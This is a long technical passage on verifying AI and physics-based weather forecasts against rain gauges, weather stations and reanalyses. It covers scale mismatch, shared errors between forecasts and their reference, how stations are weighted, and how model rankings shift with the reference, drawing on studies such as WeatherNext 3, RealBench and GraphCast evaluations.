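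Suppose a grid box contains five gauges, which record 0, 2, 8, 15 and 25 mm. Their average is 10 mm, so a perfect model of box averages forecasts 10 mm at all five, with a root mean squared error of 9.1 mm. It predicts rain at the dry gauge and 15 mm too little at the wettest. Measured against gauges, such a model will therefore seem to produce light rain too often and heavy rain too rarely.

For squared error, the spread of the gauges around their average adds 83.6 mm² to the error of every model on this grid, just as observation error adds ω². If two models have errors of 16.4 and 26.4 mm² against the box averages, the first has a skill of 38% relative to the second. Against the gauges, their errors are 100 and 110 mm², and the skill falls to 9%. If the models' grid boxes differ in size, the added amount also differs, and the models' ranking can change.

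### Four treatments, and how each can change the comparison

The evaluator first has to get a value for the station from the grid, either by taking the nearest grid point or by bilinear interpolation, which averages the four surrounding points and gives closer points more weight. Rasp and colleagues, the developers of WeatherNext 3, tried both and found that the nearest point gave worse scores, especially for coarser forecasts. Using it would have made the lead of their own finer model look bigger. They chose interpolation, which is fairer to the coarse models but still ignores hills and shorelines between the grid points.

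A second treatment, the lapse-rate adjustment, multiplies the height difference between station and grid by a standard rate of cooling and adds the result to the forecast. In the valley example, this removes the 1.95 K offset from both models and restores the 20% skill. If the evaluator adjusted only the baseline, the AI model would have a skill of −284%. For WeatherNext 3, Rasp and colleagues adjusted the forecasts on 0.25° and 0.1° grids, and the coarsest forecasts improved most. They did not adjust the model's dedicated station output because the adjustment made almost no difference there.

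The adjustment can also increase the error. On clear winter nights, cold air collects in valleys and can make them colder than the slopes above. If the valley is 2 K colder than its box average, the standard correction still warms the forecast by 1.95 K, increasing the error from 2 K to 3.95 K.

Statistical post-processing learns the corrections from past readings. Bremnes and colleagues trained a small neural network for each forecasting system on 2021 data and tested it on 2022. Its inputs were the forecast, the time of year, the lead time and the identity of the station, so it could learn corrections specific to each site. The systems were Pangu-Weather, ECMWF's HRES and ensemble, and MEPS, a physics-based ensemble for northern Europe with a 2.5 km grid. The forecasts covered temperature and wind up to 60 hours ahead.

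Without post-processing, Pangu-Weather was slightly better than the ECMWF models for temperature, mostly because it had less bias, and slightly worse for wind. MEPS was clearly the best for both. Post-processing cut the errors of the global models by up to about half, and those of MEPS by less, since it had fewer systematic errors to remove. This narrowed the gaps between the models, and Pangu-Weather and HRES performed about equally in tests at each site and lead time. MEPS remained clearly better for temperature at lead times up to about 42 hours.

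So Pangu-Weather's temperature advantage held for people who use the raw forecast for a Norwegian town, but it mostly disappeared for those who correct forecasts first, as many weather services do. An evaluator has to decide which of these users the score is for. Post-processing also learns the instrument's errors, such as a warm bias, and reproducing them improves the score.

The fourth treatment leaves each forecast's average unchanged and adds the missing uncertainty to the ensemble. Ben Bouallègue, Haiden and colleagues (2020) developed this method for rain in *Accounting for Representativeness in the Verification of Ensemble Precipitation Forecasts*. They used several independent rainfall datasets, one of them from a dense gauge network, to describe how rain at a single point relates to the average over an area.

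They described the relation with a censored shifted gamma distribution. A gamma distribution covers positive amounts and has a long tail towards high values. Shifting it left puts part of it below zero, and censoring counts everything below zero as dry. The result has a nonzero probability of no rain and a small probability of a very large amount, which is how gauges in a showery area behave.

The simplest version uses an exponential distribution (a gamma distribution with shape 1). With a made-up scale of 22.8 mm and a shift of 3 mm to the left, its mean after censoring at zero is 20 mm. The chance of a dry gauge is 1 − exp(−3/22.8), or 12%, and the chance of more than 50 mm is exp(−53/22.8), or 10%. The forecaster who took 20 mm to mean some risk of 50 mm was right.

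To score an ensemble, the evaluator replaces each member's box value with a random draw from the distribution of point values for that box value, then computes the CRPS or Brier score as usual. This applies the method of widening the forecast by the reference's error to the difference in scale between a box and a point. Ben Bouallègue, in *Accounting for representativeness in the verification of ensemble forecasts* (2020), extended the method to temperature with a normal distribution and to wind speed with a truncated normal distribution, which rules out negative speeds. The parameters depend only on the grid spacing, so the same method works for any ensemble.

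The method is simple, so it treats every station as a random point in its grid box. It does not account for a fixed offset, such as a station that sits 300 m below the model terrain, so the elevation correction has to come first. The method also widens a coarse ensemble more than a fine one, as it should. An ensemble trained directly on station readings already reflects how much single points vary, so perturbing it would count the same uncertainty twice.

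### AI models at real stations

Northern Norway has narrow fjords and steep coasts, which a 25 km grid cannot represent. In *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway*, Chen, Uebbing and colleagues (2026) compared wind speed forecasts from two AI models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Nvidia's FourCastNet 3, with those from HRES. The comparison covered 12 stations in the region from 2016 to 2022, at lead times from 6 to 72 hours. All three models were on a 0.25° grid with bilinear interpolation, and each had about 367,000 forecasts. Chen and colleagues then repeated the comparison with ERA5 as the reference.

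| Model | RMSE against stations (m/s) | RMSE against ERA5 (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.89 | 1.31 |
| GraphCast | 2.94 | 1.14 |
| FourCastNet 3 | 2.96 | 1.24 |

HRES is the best of the three models at the stations and the worst against ERA5. Squaring these averages gives GraphCast a skill of about 24% over HRES against ERA5 and about −3% at the stations. Representativeness error shared equally by all three models would shrink the gap without reversing the ranking, so the models must also differ in some other way. Both AI models were trained on ERA5 and started their forecasts from it. HRES runs on a finer grid before its output is coarsened for the archive, and may keep some of the local wind.

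The ranking of the models at the stations is not very secure. When Chen and colleagues resampled the 12 stations at random, only the difference between FourCastNet 3 and HRES was statistically significant. When they resampled days and kept the stations fixed, all the differences were significant. HRES was therefore better at these 12 stations in these years, but 12 stations are weak evidence about other fjords. They also scored a single random member of FourCastNet 3 instead of its ensemble mean, which puts that model at a disadvantage on squared error.

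Most of the station error has little to do with forecasting. ERA5 has no lead time, yet its RMSE at these stations was 2.71 m/s, so its mean squared error was nearly 90% of HRES's. CARRA1, an Arctic reanalysis with a 2.5 km grid, had an RMSE of 2.41 m/s. Some of the difference between the two reanalyses must come from grid size.

A model can also have a low error for the wrong reason. At Bardufoss, a valley sheltered by mountains, all three models had their smallest errors. Chen and colleagues suspect that the coarse models treat the whole area as rough mountain terrain, which slows the wind, so they forecast calm air without reproducing the conditions in the valley.

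When the observed wind was at least 10.8 m/s, all three forecasts were about 5 m/s too low on average. FourCastNet 3 had the lowest error in these cases, 5.77 m/s against 6.05 for HRES. But selecting cases by a high station reading picks out moments when the station was windier than its grid box, so a perfect model of the box would also look too weak. This selection also favours models that generally forecast stronger winds, as FourCastNet 3 does.

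Guk (2026), in *GraphCast faithfully reproduces ERA5 near-surface wind speed at Antarctic stations*, compared GraphCast's one-day forecasts with ERA5 and with readings at four low-lying stations from 2018 to 2020. GraphCast was close to ERA5 at all four stations, but ERA5 was far from the readings, and GraphCast was even further from them at three. Guk compared monthly means, which mostly average out gusts and passing storms, so the remaining errors are persistent. A likely contributor is wind that flows down the ice sheet along channels smaller than a grid box. Guk calls the results preliminary, and four stations are a small sample, but a score against ERA5 alone would have made GraphCast look excellent at these stations.

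The largest regional test covers India. Gupta and colleagues ran seven AI systems for 2022 and compared temperature and wind with readings from 458 stations of the Indian Meteorological Department. Mean absolute errors were 15 to 45% larger against the stations than against ERA5. The relative gap widened with lead time, and at 15 days the station errors were about twice the ERA5 errors. A constant mismatch between station and grid box would make the relative gap shrink, because it would account for less of the total error as forecast errors grew. Representativeness alone therefore cannot explain the gap. One possible reason is that forecasts drift towards a typical ERA5 state, which would keep them closer to ERA5 than to the stations.

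AIFS and Microsoft's Aurora had the smallest temperature errors at the stations, while FourCastNet and GraphCast did best for east–west wind and AIFS did best for north–south wind.

Gupta and colleagues compared rain forecasts from three models with gauge measurements during the monsoon. The models produced too much light rain and too few days above 50 mm, as would a perfect forecast of the grid-box average. Gauge totals are probably too low because of splashing, wind and gaps in the network, which could explain why the models looked slightly too wet overall. GraphCast also missed more of the heaviest rain than AIFS, which a difference of scale cannot explain because their grids are similar in size.

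WeatherReal covers the whole world, and its main version has 12,901 temperature stations for 2023. Jin and colleagues used it to score four forecasts up to seven days ahead: Aurora, which starts from ECMWF's analysis; MS-Point, which corrects physics-based forecasts using station readings and feeds Microsoft's weather services; ECMWF's own forecast; and the American GFS.

| Forecast | Temperature RMSE (K) | Wind speed RMSE (m/s) |
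|---|---|---|
| MS-Point | 2.258 | 1.753 |
| Aurora | 2.417 | 2.186 |
| ECMWF | 2.766 | 2.251 |
| GFS | 3.168 | 2.455 |

Aurora's squared error is 24% lower than ECMWF's for temperature and 6% lower for wind, while MS-Point's is 33% and 39% lower. MS-Point used an ECMWF run 12 hours older than the one it beat, so it cannot have had much more information about the coming weather, and its gain must come mainly from correcting for local conditions. For wind near the ground, that correction reduced error far more than switching from a physics-based model to an AI one.

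Jin and colleagues repeated the test with a second network of over 53,000 temperature stations, many of them run by volunteers in the United States. Errors were noticeably higher for every model, partly because the instruments and sites were worse. But the order of the models hardly changed. Aurora still led ECMWF and GFS, except on sea-level pressure, where all were level for about the first four days.

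### When a finer model is better and when it only fits better

WeatherNext 3 has the largest reported gains at stations. Rasp and colleagues scored it for 2024 at airport stations that were not in its training data. At short lead times, its CRPS for temperature was up to 30% lower than that of its predecessor, WeatherNext 2, and up to 40% lower than that of the IFS ensemble. For wind speed, where the model was not trained on station data, the improvement was about 5%.

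Part of such a gain can come from a closer match in scale between the model grid and the stations. Suppose two models forecast large-scale weather equally well, with an error of 1 K² at one day and 10 K² at ten days. Mismatch with the stations adds 1.5 K² to the coarse model's error and 0.5 K² to the fine model's. The fine model then has a skill of 40% relative to the coarse one at one day and 9% at ten days. This unequal mismatch creates apparent skill at short lead times, whereas the noise common to both models in the previous section hid skill there.

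Real improvements in short-range forecasting would also give a gain that fades, so the shape of the curve is not enough to tell the two apart. As a check, Rasp and colleagues scored WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext 3 against the 0.1° analysis using only the grid points that both models share, at 0.5° spacing. WeatherNext 3 still beat WeatherNext 2, but by less. They concluded that the improvement came from both better general skill and higher resolution.

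A comparison with post-processed forecasts would be more informative. WeatherNext 3's station output takes the site's elevation and whether it is on land as inputs, so one model does the correction that post-processing would add in a second step. The IFS ensemble was adjusted only for elevation. Bremnes and colleagues cut errors by up to half with post-processing alone, so a 40% gain over a nearly raw ensemble could come largely from local correction. The 40% gain is still harder to achieve than theirs, because their network had trained on data from every test station, while WeatherNext 3 had to predict at new ones. Its errors were only a few percent lower at the stations it had trained on.

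The mismatch between a point measurement and a grid-box forecast matters to a weather service that already has good local corrections and is choosing which model to feed into them. For someone who only wants tomorrow's temperature in the garden, the model with the lower station error is better.

Scale can also make finer models score worse at stations. Suppose a shower drops 10 mm on one of two neighbouring stations. A fine model predicts the shower but puts it on the other station, so its squared errors are 100 and 100 mm². A coarse model spreads the rain and forecasts 5 mm at both, with squared errors of 25 and 25 mm². Even a forecast of no rain, with 100 and 0 mm², scores better than the fine model. *Why, when a model resolution is improved*, by the international verification working group JWGFVR, describes this double penalty. Many AI models produce smooth fields that avoid it, so they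 can score better at stations than a detailed physics-based model without placing the rain any better. One remedy is to average both forecasts and observations over the same larger area before scoring, which removes the advantage of blurring but also discards any real local detail.

### Whose weather counts

A simple average weights every station equally, so it mostly measures skill where stations are dense. WeatherReal's stations are concentrated in the eastern United States, western and southern Europe, Japan and south-eastern Australia, with very few in South America, central Africa and the Tibetan Plateau. Reporting frequency adds to the imbalance, since stations in the United States, Europe and Japan mostly report every hour, those in China and Russia every three hours, and many in India and Africa less often. The 67% of WeatherReal's temperature stations that report hourly supply about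 89% of the temperature readings. Scoring forecasts only every six hours avoids most of the imbalance caused by reporting frequency.

One station can also count more than once in a score, because databases sometimes list it under several names. Jin and colleagues merged entries with similar locations, heights and names if at least 70% of their simultaneous readings agreed.

The way stations are weighted can decide which model scores better. Suppose two regions have equal area, but one has 9,000 stations and the other has 1,000. The AI model has a mean squared error of 1.0 K² in the first region and 3.0 in the second, while the baseline has 1.25 and 2.5. Averaged over all stations, the error is 1.2 for the AI model and 1.375 for the baseline, a skill of 13%. If the regions count equally, the averages are 2.0 and 1.875, and the skill is −7%. If the second region has three quarters of the people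 and the evaluator weights by population, the skill is −14%.

For area weighting, the evaluator can divide the globe into boxes, average the stations in each, and then weight each box's average by its area. Density weighting does much the same by giving less weight to stations with more neighbours. Both make the score noisier. In the example with equal regions, the 10,000 stations give only as much precision as 3,600 equally weighted ones would, if their errors are independent and equally large. In a region with a single station, one badly placed thermometer can represent thousands of square kilometres.

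Weighting cannot help where there are no stations. WeatherNext 3 used artificial stations to reduce its biases in the Andes and the Himalayas, and its scores at the held-out stations got no worse. But a random sample of an uneven network includes few stations in high mountains, so a model with the original biases could have scored about as well. A held-out station in Germany also has many nearby stations in the training data, so its score is weak evidence of how the model would do in a valley with none. Holding out whole regions would be a harder and more informative test.

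## Analyses as the reference: when forecast and truth come from the same system

An analysis covers the whole globe and describes grid boxes, as a forecast does, so it avoids the gaps and scale mismatch of station data. But weather centres build analyses partly from forecasts, and most AI models are trained on analyses. A forecast and its reference can therefore share errors, in which case the noise in the reference no longer adds the same amount to every forecaster's mean squared error.

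### The covariance term

With x for the truth, y = x + e for the reference and f for the forecast, the difference f − y equals (f − x) − e. If the reference is right on average, then

E(f − y)² = E(f − x)² + Var(e) − 2 Cov(f − x, e)

The first term is the forecast's true mean squared error, and Var(e) is the ω² of the earlier sections. When the forecast tends to be too warm in the same places and hours as the reference, the covariance is positive and lowers the score.

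Suppose a reference has an error variance of 0.5 K². Forecaster A has a true mean squared error of 1.0 K² and errors uncorrelated with the reference's, so it scores 1.5 K². Forecaster B has a true mean squared error of 1.25 K², but its errors have a covariance of 0.3 K² with the reference's, so it scores 1.25 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 1.15 K². B's true error is 25% larger than A's, yet its measured error is 23% smaller. The correlation between B's errors and the reference's is only 0.38 in this example, and any correlation above 0.16 would put B ahead. Scoring over a larger sample would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

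In the extreme case, a forecaster that reproduces the reference exactly, mistakes included, gets an error score of zero even though its true error is Var(e). Subtracting ω² from every score does not fix this, because the covariance differs between forecasters. Measuring the covariance requires the truth or a second reference with unrelated errors.

### How a forecast comes to share the reference's errors

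A forecast can share errors with the analysis used to score it because the forecast helped produce that analysis. In the first section's example, the analysis gave one fifth of the weight to a short forecast (typical error 1 K) and four fifths to a thermometer (0.5 K), so one fifth of the forecast's error passes into the analysis. The analysis has an error variance of 0.2 K², and the covariance between its error and the forecast's is also 0.2 K². Scored against this analysis, the forecast has a mean squared error of 1 + 0.2 − 2(0.2) = 0.8 K², which is lower than its true value of 1 K². Against an equally accurate analysis from an unrelated system, it would be 1.2 K².

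The effect is largest where observations are poorest. Over a remote ocean where the only instrument has a typical error of 2 K, the forecast gets four fifths of the weight in the analysis and scores 0.2 K² against it. A second forecast with unrelated errors would score 1.7 K² against the same analysis, even though its true error is smaller, at 0.9 K².

Only the short forecast goes directly into the next analysis. Longer forecasts share errors with it mainly because they started from an earlier analysis in the same chain, and new errors soon outgrow the shared ones. *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an AI system that makes analyses directly from observations, reports that forecast error roughly doubles each day. Scoring a weather centre against its own analysis therefore improves its results mainly at short lead times. *Verification against in-situ observations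 for Data-Driven Weather Prediction* (Ramavajjala and Mitra, 2023) made this point early in the debate about AI models, citing older work by Bowler. *On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations* (2023) also warns that the errors of forecasts a few hours ahead are unlikely to be independent of analysis errors, and that a positive correlation between the two overstates skill.

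A bias in the weather model can last much longer. If the model runs 0.5 K too cold over sea ice and pulls its analysis 0.5 K too cold as well, the bias does not show up in the score at any lead time. In *WP-MIP*, a comparison of AI and physics-based models supported by the World Meteorological Organization, McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) call such scoring "incestuous". They cite Caron and Casati (2025) for the concern that systematic errors in a centre's cycle of forecasts and analyses favour that centre's own model. Environment and Climate Change Canada's Montreal workshop, *Verification of AI models in Operational Centers* (2025), also listed verification against a centre's own analysis as a research topic.

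A forecast can also pick up the reference's errors through training. A model trained to minimise squared error against y learns the expected value of y given the starting state, which is the expected truth plus the expected error of the reference. If ERA5 is regularly too warm in some valley on clear nights, a well-trained model will be too warm there too. Forecaster B could be such a model. Suppose its forecast of the actual weather has an error variance of 0.95 K², and it also reproduces a predictable part of the reference's error with a variance of 0.3 K², leaving an unpredictable part of 0.2 K². Its error against the truth is then 0.95 + 0.3 = 1.25 K², but its score against the reference is 0.95 + 0.2 = 1.15 K². Where the reference's error is a fixed feature of a place, this advantage does not fade with lead time.

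Wahl points out in *Observation-based verification of AI weather prediction models* (2026) that developers adjust physics-based models to reduce discrepancies with observations.

There is good evidence that AI models learn how ERA5 was produced as well as how the weather behaves. ERA5 blends in observations in 12-hour windows that start at 09 and 21 UTC, although nothing in the weather itself changes at those times. A forecast step from 00 to 06 UTC stays within one window, so the model only has to imitate the version of the IFS behind ERA5. The step from 06 to 12 UTC crosses into a new window, so the model also has to predict the effect of a new batch of observations. Rasp and colleagues found that, as a result, the scores of AI models in WeatherBench 2 zigzag every six hours.

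The windows also matter for starting conditions, because an ERA5 field for 06 UTC uses only three hours of later measurements, while the midnight field uses nine. GraphCast's developers found that its error differed by up to 5% between starting times for this reason. The HealDA team (Gupta and colleagues) estimates that differences in look-ahead can shift an error curve by 12 hours of lead time or more.

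### Scoring each model against its own analysis

Let A and B each have an analysis of their own, both with an error variance of 0.5 K². Each forecaster's errors have a covariance of 0.3 K² with its own analysis and none with any other. The possible scores, in K², are these:

| Reference | Score of A (true error 1.0) | Score of B (true error 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| A's analysis | 0.90 | 1.75 |
| B's analysis | 1.50 | 1.15 |
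| Each forecaster's own analysis | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| A third, unrelated analysis | 1.50 | 1.75 |

Scoring each forecaster against its own analysis gives the right order and the right gap, 0.25 K². This is the best argument for the convention that WeatherBench 2 took over from the GraphCast paper. Each side has the same advantage, and no model starts with an error at hour zero. Rasp and colleagues report that this initial penalty shrinks with lead time but that part of it persists for temperature near the ground, probably because of a bias between ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis. (For rainfall the operational fields had no accumulated totals, so they scored the IFS against ERA5 as well. HRES still had the best result on their main rainfall score, which sorts days into dry, light and heavy.)

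The strongest empirical support comes from Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*. They wanted a measure that does not reward a model just for being trained on squared error. For each grid point and lead time, they took a year of single-valued forecasts with the matching reference values and converted each forecast into a probability distribution. The conversion minimizes the mean CRPS, subject to the constraint that a higher forecast never gets a lower distribution, and the resulting minimum is the potential CRPS. A forecast that is always exactly 2 K too warm gets a potential CRPS of zero, just like a perfect one, because the conversion removes the offset.

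Gneiting and colleagues compared the two references using WeatherBench 2 data for 2020 on a 1.5° grid. They evaluated two versions each of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, one started from ERA5 and scored against it, the other started from the operational analysis and scored against that. The two models, three variables and five lead times gave 30 pairs of skill values. The largest gap was for Pangu-Weather's one-day temperature forecast, which had a skill of .843 with the operational analysis and .865 with ERA5. In the other 29 pairs the gap was at most .018. They took this close agreement as a sign of the quality of both references.

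This result offers only limited reassurance. The baseline was a climatology that pools all seasons, which is easy to beat, so skill values at short lead times are all close to 1. Skills of .865 and .843 correspond to errors of 13.5% and 15.7% of the baseline's, so one version has 14% less error than the other. Rival models often differ by less than that. The conversion also removes any fixed offset between forecast and reference, which is one of the main ways in which two analyses differ. Every forecast in these pairs was scored against the analysis it started from, so the comparison cannot measure how large that advantage is.

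The convention also depends on the two analyses being equally hard to predict. If B's covariance with its own analysis were 0.45 K² instead of 0.3, B would score 0.85 and beat A. Gupta and colleagues raise the same problem for ensembles. The CRPS is proper for any one reference, but the best possible expected score depends on the reference. Two ensembles can each describe their own reference perfectly and still score differently. If the outcome has a Gaussian spread of 1 K around the forecast for the first and 0.9 K for the second, because the second reference is blurrier, the expected scores are 0.564 and 0.508 K, so the second ensemble looks 10% better without containing more information.

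Gupta and colleagues use the example of Huracan, an AI system that makes its own analysis from observations and then forecasts from it. Its developers reported that it matched or beat the IFS ensemble for most variables and lead times when each system was scored against its own analysis. Gupta and colleagues calculate that a blurrier reference can shift this kind of comparison by a day of lead time, a gain that they note takes traditional model development about a decade. They scored their own forecasts against ERA5 and found them less than 24 hours behind the IFS ensemble. But HealDA and the forecast model they attached to it were both trained on ERA5, so the true gap may be larger.

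### One reference for everyone

With a common reference, all forecasters have the same target and the CRPS is proper again, but the result depends on whose analysis is used. In the table, A's lead is 0.85 K² instead of 0.25 K² when the reference is A's analysis, and the order reverses when it is B's. An unrelated third analysis would be ideal, although *On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations* notes that another centre's analysis may be less accurate or use a different grid.

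Gneiting and colleagues also compared HRES with the ERA5-based versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the same reference, once with ERA5 and once with the operational analysis. For sea-level pressure and wind speed, the order was generally the same both times, with GraphCast first and HRES last. For temperature at 2 metres, the order depended on the reference. To test whether the temperature differences were real, they randomly flipped the signs of blocks of consecutive score differences 1,000 times and checked how unusual the actual difference was. They did this at each of 29,040 grid points, and at very many the difference between HRES and an AI model was not significant. When all three models started from the operational analysis and were scored against it, GraphCast was best for temperature at every lead time and HRES beat Pangu-Weather.

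Starting conditions complicate any such test. When scored against ERA5, the versions that started from ERA5 did better than those that started from the operational analysis, most clearly for GraphCast's one-day temperature forecasts. When scored against the operational analysis, neither version had a consistent lead. This may be because an ERA5 start benefits from later observations while an operational start matches the reference, and the two advantages roughly offset each other.

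Storm Ciarán, in November 2023, was an early case in which the choice of analysis mattered. Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues (2023), in *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?*, started four AI models from the same operational analysis as HRES, 48 hours before the storm's peak. All four forecast the central pressure well, and the operational analysis and ERA5 agreed on its minimum, 954 hPa. But the strongest wind was 34 metres per second in the operational analysis and 30 in ERA5. HRES had forecast 36 and the AI models 25 to 26. Against the operational analysis, HRES was 2 metres per second too high and the AI models were 8 to 9 too low. Against ERA5, HRES was 6 too high and the AI models were 4 to 5 too low, so the AI models had the smaller error on this one measure.

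Charlton-Perez and colleagues had good reason not to draw that conclusion. They expected the operational analysis to be closer to the truth because it comes from a newer model with a 9 km grid, and they included ERA5 to show how well an AI model could do given its training data. The AI models fell short even of ERA5. Forecasts with ERA5's own version of the IFS did not have the low bias, so coarse training data alone cannot explain it. This is one peak value from one storm, but it shows how a smoother reference can hide a weakness that matters for warnings.

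WeatherBench 2 also offers a baseline that ECMWF produced by rerunning the 2016 version of the IFS from ERA5 starting states on a grid of about 30 km. These runs have the same starting conditions, late observations and reference as the AI models. They are a fair baseline for testing whether machine learning beats physics under equal conditions, but not whether it beats today's best physics-based forecast, because the older, coarser model is probably weaker than the current one.

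### Scoring against several references

If no single reference is neutral, an evaluator can repeat the scoring with several and see whether the conclusion changes. Gneiting and colleagues recommend this where models start from different analyses, with significance tests if the rankings differ. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) extended the potential CRPS to extreme weather and found broadly consistent results against ERA5 and the operational analysis. GraphCast and FuXi, another AI model, were ahead in most settings. They state that their evaluation does not account for errors in either reference. Both references are IFS products, so agreement between them cannot reveal the errors they share. For record-breaking heat, the best-scoring model can differ even between these two related references.

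The largest comparison of this kind among AI models is Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *RealBench*. They tested models on the weather of 2025, which none had trained on, against ERA5, ECMWF's operational analysis and more than 10,000 stations. The root mean squared errors for temperature one day ahead, in K, were:

| Model | ERA5 | Operational analysis | Stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 0.70 | 0.89 | 2.33 |
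| FengWu | 0.71 | 0.84 | 2.29 |
| FuXi | 0.71 | 0.87 | 2.29 |
| AIFS | 0.72 | 0.90 | 2.28 |
| Aurora | 0.72 | 0.84 | 2.35 |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.85 | 1.03 | 2.46 |
| Stormer | 1.09 | 1.26 | 2.67 |

GraphCast ranks first against ERA5 but fourth against both the operational analysis and the station observations. Among the leading five models, AIFS is last against both analyses (tied with Aurora on ERA5) but first at the stations. These five differ by a few hundredths of a kelvin, so a small change in scores could reorder them under any reference. Pangu-Weather and Stormer are the bottom two against all three references.

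The errors change much more than Gneiting and colleagues' skill values did. GraphCast's squared error is about 60% larger against the operational analysis than against ERA5, even though each reference matches the forecast's starting conditions. This is probably partly because Li and colleagues scored the raw forecasts on a 0.25° grid without removing offsets. For GraphCast's temperature near the ground, the gap closes by ten days, when the errors are 2.75 and 2.72 K. GraphCast also has larger errors against the operational analysis for other variables. Its one-day temperature error at the 850 hPa pressure level, about 1.5 km up, is 0.66 K against ERA5 and 0.77 K against the operational analysis, and its ten-day error for east–west wind at 10 metres is 4.13 and 4.40 metres per second. But for the height of the 500 hPa surface, about 5.5 km up, all seven models have a lower three-day error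 against the operational analysis than against ERA5. These three-day results run against the systematic loss of accuracy outside ERA5 that Li and colleagues describe. Their test also included no purely physics-based model, so it cannot show whether ERA5 favours AI models over the IFS.

Scoring a forecast against different kinds of reference is a better check than scoring it against two related analyses. Rauba, Cikojević and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables*, scored GEM-2, an AI ensemble from the company Salient, against both ERA5 and weather stations. They found that it beat the American and European physics-based ensembles against both references, and concluded that its lead is unlikely to be a by-product of training on ERA5. This is reasonable evidence about the ranking, but weaker evidence about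 the size of the lead.

WP-MIP supplies analyses from the Canadian, US, UK and Russian centres and from ECMWF, all on one common grid. Its forecasts start from 122 dates in 2024, three days apart, which fall after most AI models' training periods. Participants can submit one set of forecasts started from their own centre's analysis and another started from ECMWF's, which separates the effect of the starting state from that of the model. By July 2026 the archive held 42 forecast contributions. An evaluator could leave out ECMWF's analysis when judging an AI model trained on ERA5, and the UK analysis when judging the Met Office's model.

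Scoring a forecast against analyses from all five centres reduces the problem but does not remove it. The centres use many of the same satellite measurements, so some of their errors are probably alike. It also does not show which reference is right when two disagree, and a developer with five sets of results can publish the most favourable one.

### Whether stations escape the problem

Scoring only against stations can avoid this problem because their measurements don't come from a weather model, but the scale mismatch described in the previous section can hide real differences between models. Ramavajjala and Mitra scored forecasts against hourly station observations from 2020. Up to 48 hours ahead, ERA5 itself, the IFS and a version of FourCastNet trained on ERA5 had nearly the same errors for most variables and regions, and the advantages that AI models had shown against analyses largely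 disappeared. They started FourCastNet from a coarser version of ERA5 because they could not get operational starting states for it.

Wahl argues that an AI model trained on a reanalysis should have about the same errors at stations as the reanalysis does. A larger error suggests that the model imitates the reanalysis badly, while a smaller one raises the question of where the extra information came from. The RealBench results fit this expectation, since ERA5 differs from the stations by about 2.1 K on average and the best one-day forecasts by about 2.3 K. FourCastNet's rainfall forecasts are an exception, with a lower error at the gauges than the ERA5 data they came from. But a forecast of no rain anywhere had a lower error still, so the model most likely gained by predicting too little rain, which squared error rewards.

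Stations are also less independent than they seem, because weather centres feed station reports into ERA5 and the operational analysis. In the earlier example, the analysis takes four fifths of its value from the thermometer. Its mean squared error is 0.05 K² when scored against that thermometer, but would be 0.45 K² against an equally accurate one that the analysis had not used. ERA5's measured error at stations, which evaluators often use as the benchmark for what a model can achieve, may therefore be too low.

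A forecast is less likely than an analysis to share errors with the observations used to check it, because the random error of tomorrow's reading cannot influence a forecast issued today. But a lasting fault, such as a badly placed sensor, affects today's analysis and tomorrow's reading in the same direction unless the centre corrects for it. Also, if a forecast starts from ERA5 at 00 UTC and is checked against a station at 06 UTC, the station's reading may already have influenced the starting state.

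Even when forecasts are scored against stations, quality control can let the reanalysis influence the result. Stations sometimes report impossible values, and the easiest way to find them is to compare them with ERA5. Ramavajjala and Mitra dropped temperatures more than 20 °C away from ERA5's value. This removes only gross errors, and even the 12 °C gap on Skyros would have passed. A strict limit would bias the scores in ERA5's favor. If stations and ERA5 typically differ by 2 K, with a Gaussian distribution, a limit of 3 K would discard 13% of the readings and reduce ERA5's apparent error to 1.5 K. Any model that closely imitates ERA5 would also appear more accurate.

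Li and colleagues used a less conventional rule. They divided each station value by ERA5's value for the same place and replaced it with ERA5's if the ratio exceeded 6 for temperature in degrees Celsius or 7 for wind speed. The rule works poorly for Celsius temperatures because their zero is arbitrary. If ERA5 gives 0.5 °C and the station reports a plausible 3.1 °C, the ratio is 6.2 and the rule replaces the reading. If ERA5 gives 30 °C, a reading of 100 °C passes. The rule would also replace a wind reading of 7.5 metres per second where ERA5 has 1, although a local wind through a valley can easily cause that difference. Each replacement turns a score against the station into a score against ERA5, and the replacements fall where the station and ERA5 disagree most in relative terms.

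Models that learn directly from observations avoid ERA5's errors but can pick up those of the station network. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) presents ObsCast, a system for the contiguous United States that learns from raw observations. Its gridded rainfall estimates agreed with gauges about equally well at training stations and at stations held back from training. This is a good test for memorisation of individual stations, but it cannot detect an error common to the whole network. If gauges in general catch too little rain, a model trained on some of them would also forecast too little and still score well at the rest.

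The same caution applies to the Real-Time Mesoscale Analysis, the gridded reference for ObsCast's near-surface variables. The American weather service designs this hourly 2.5 km product to follow observations closely, which makes it a better reference for local weather than ERA5. But some of the station reports used to produce it may also have gone into ObsCast. If so, the covariance term returns even though the two share no weather model.

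## Record-breaking heat: a ranking that depends on the reference

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (April 2026) reported in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that ECMWF's HRES forecast predicts record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at nearly all lead times. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if the models had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have trouble extrapolating, whereas physical equations still hold in unprecedented weather. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) publicised the result, quoting co-author Sebastian Engelke as saying that for the most extreme events "physics-based models remain indispensable".

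The researchers told Physics World (2026) that they were now testing AI ensembles and suspected similar limits. In October two other groups published such tests for 2022, and both concluded that AI ensembles generally forecast record heat better than the IFS ensemble. Both groups argue for comparing ensembles with each other, rather than comparing a single physics-based run with AI models trained to forecast the average outcome. But they also found that the ranking can change with the reference.

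### Three uses of a reference

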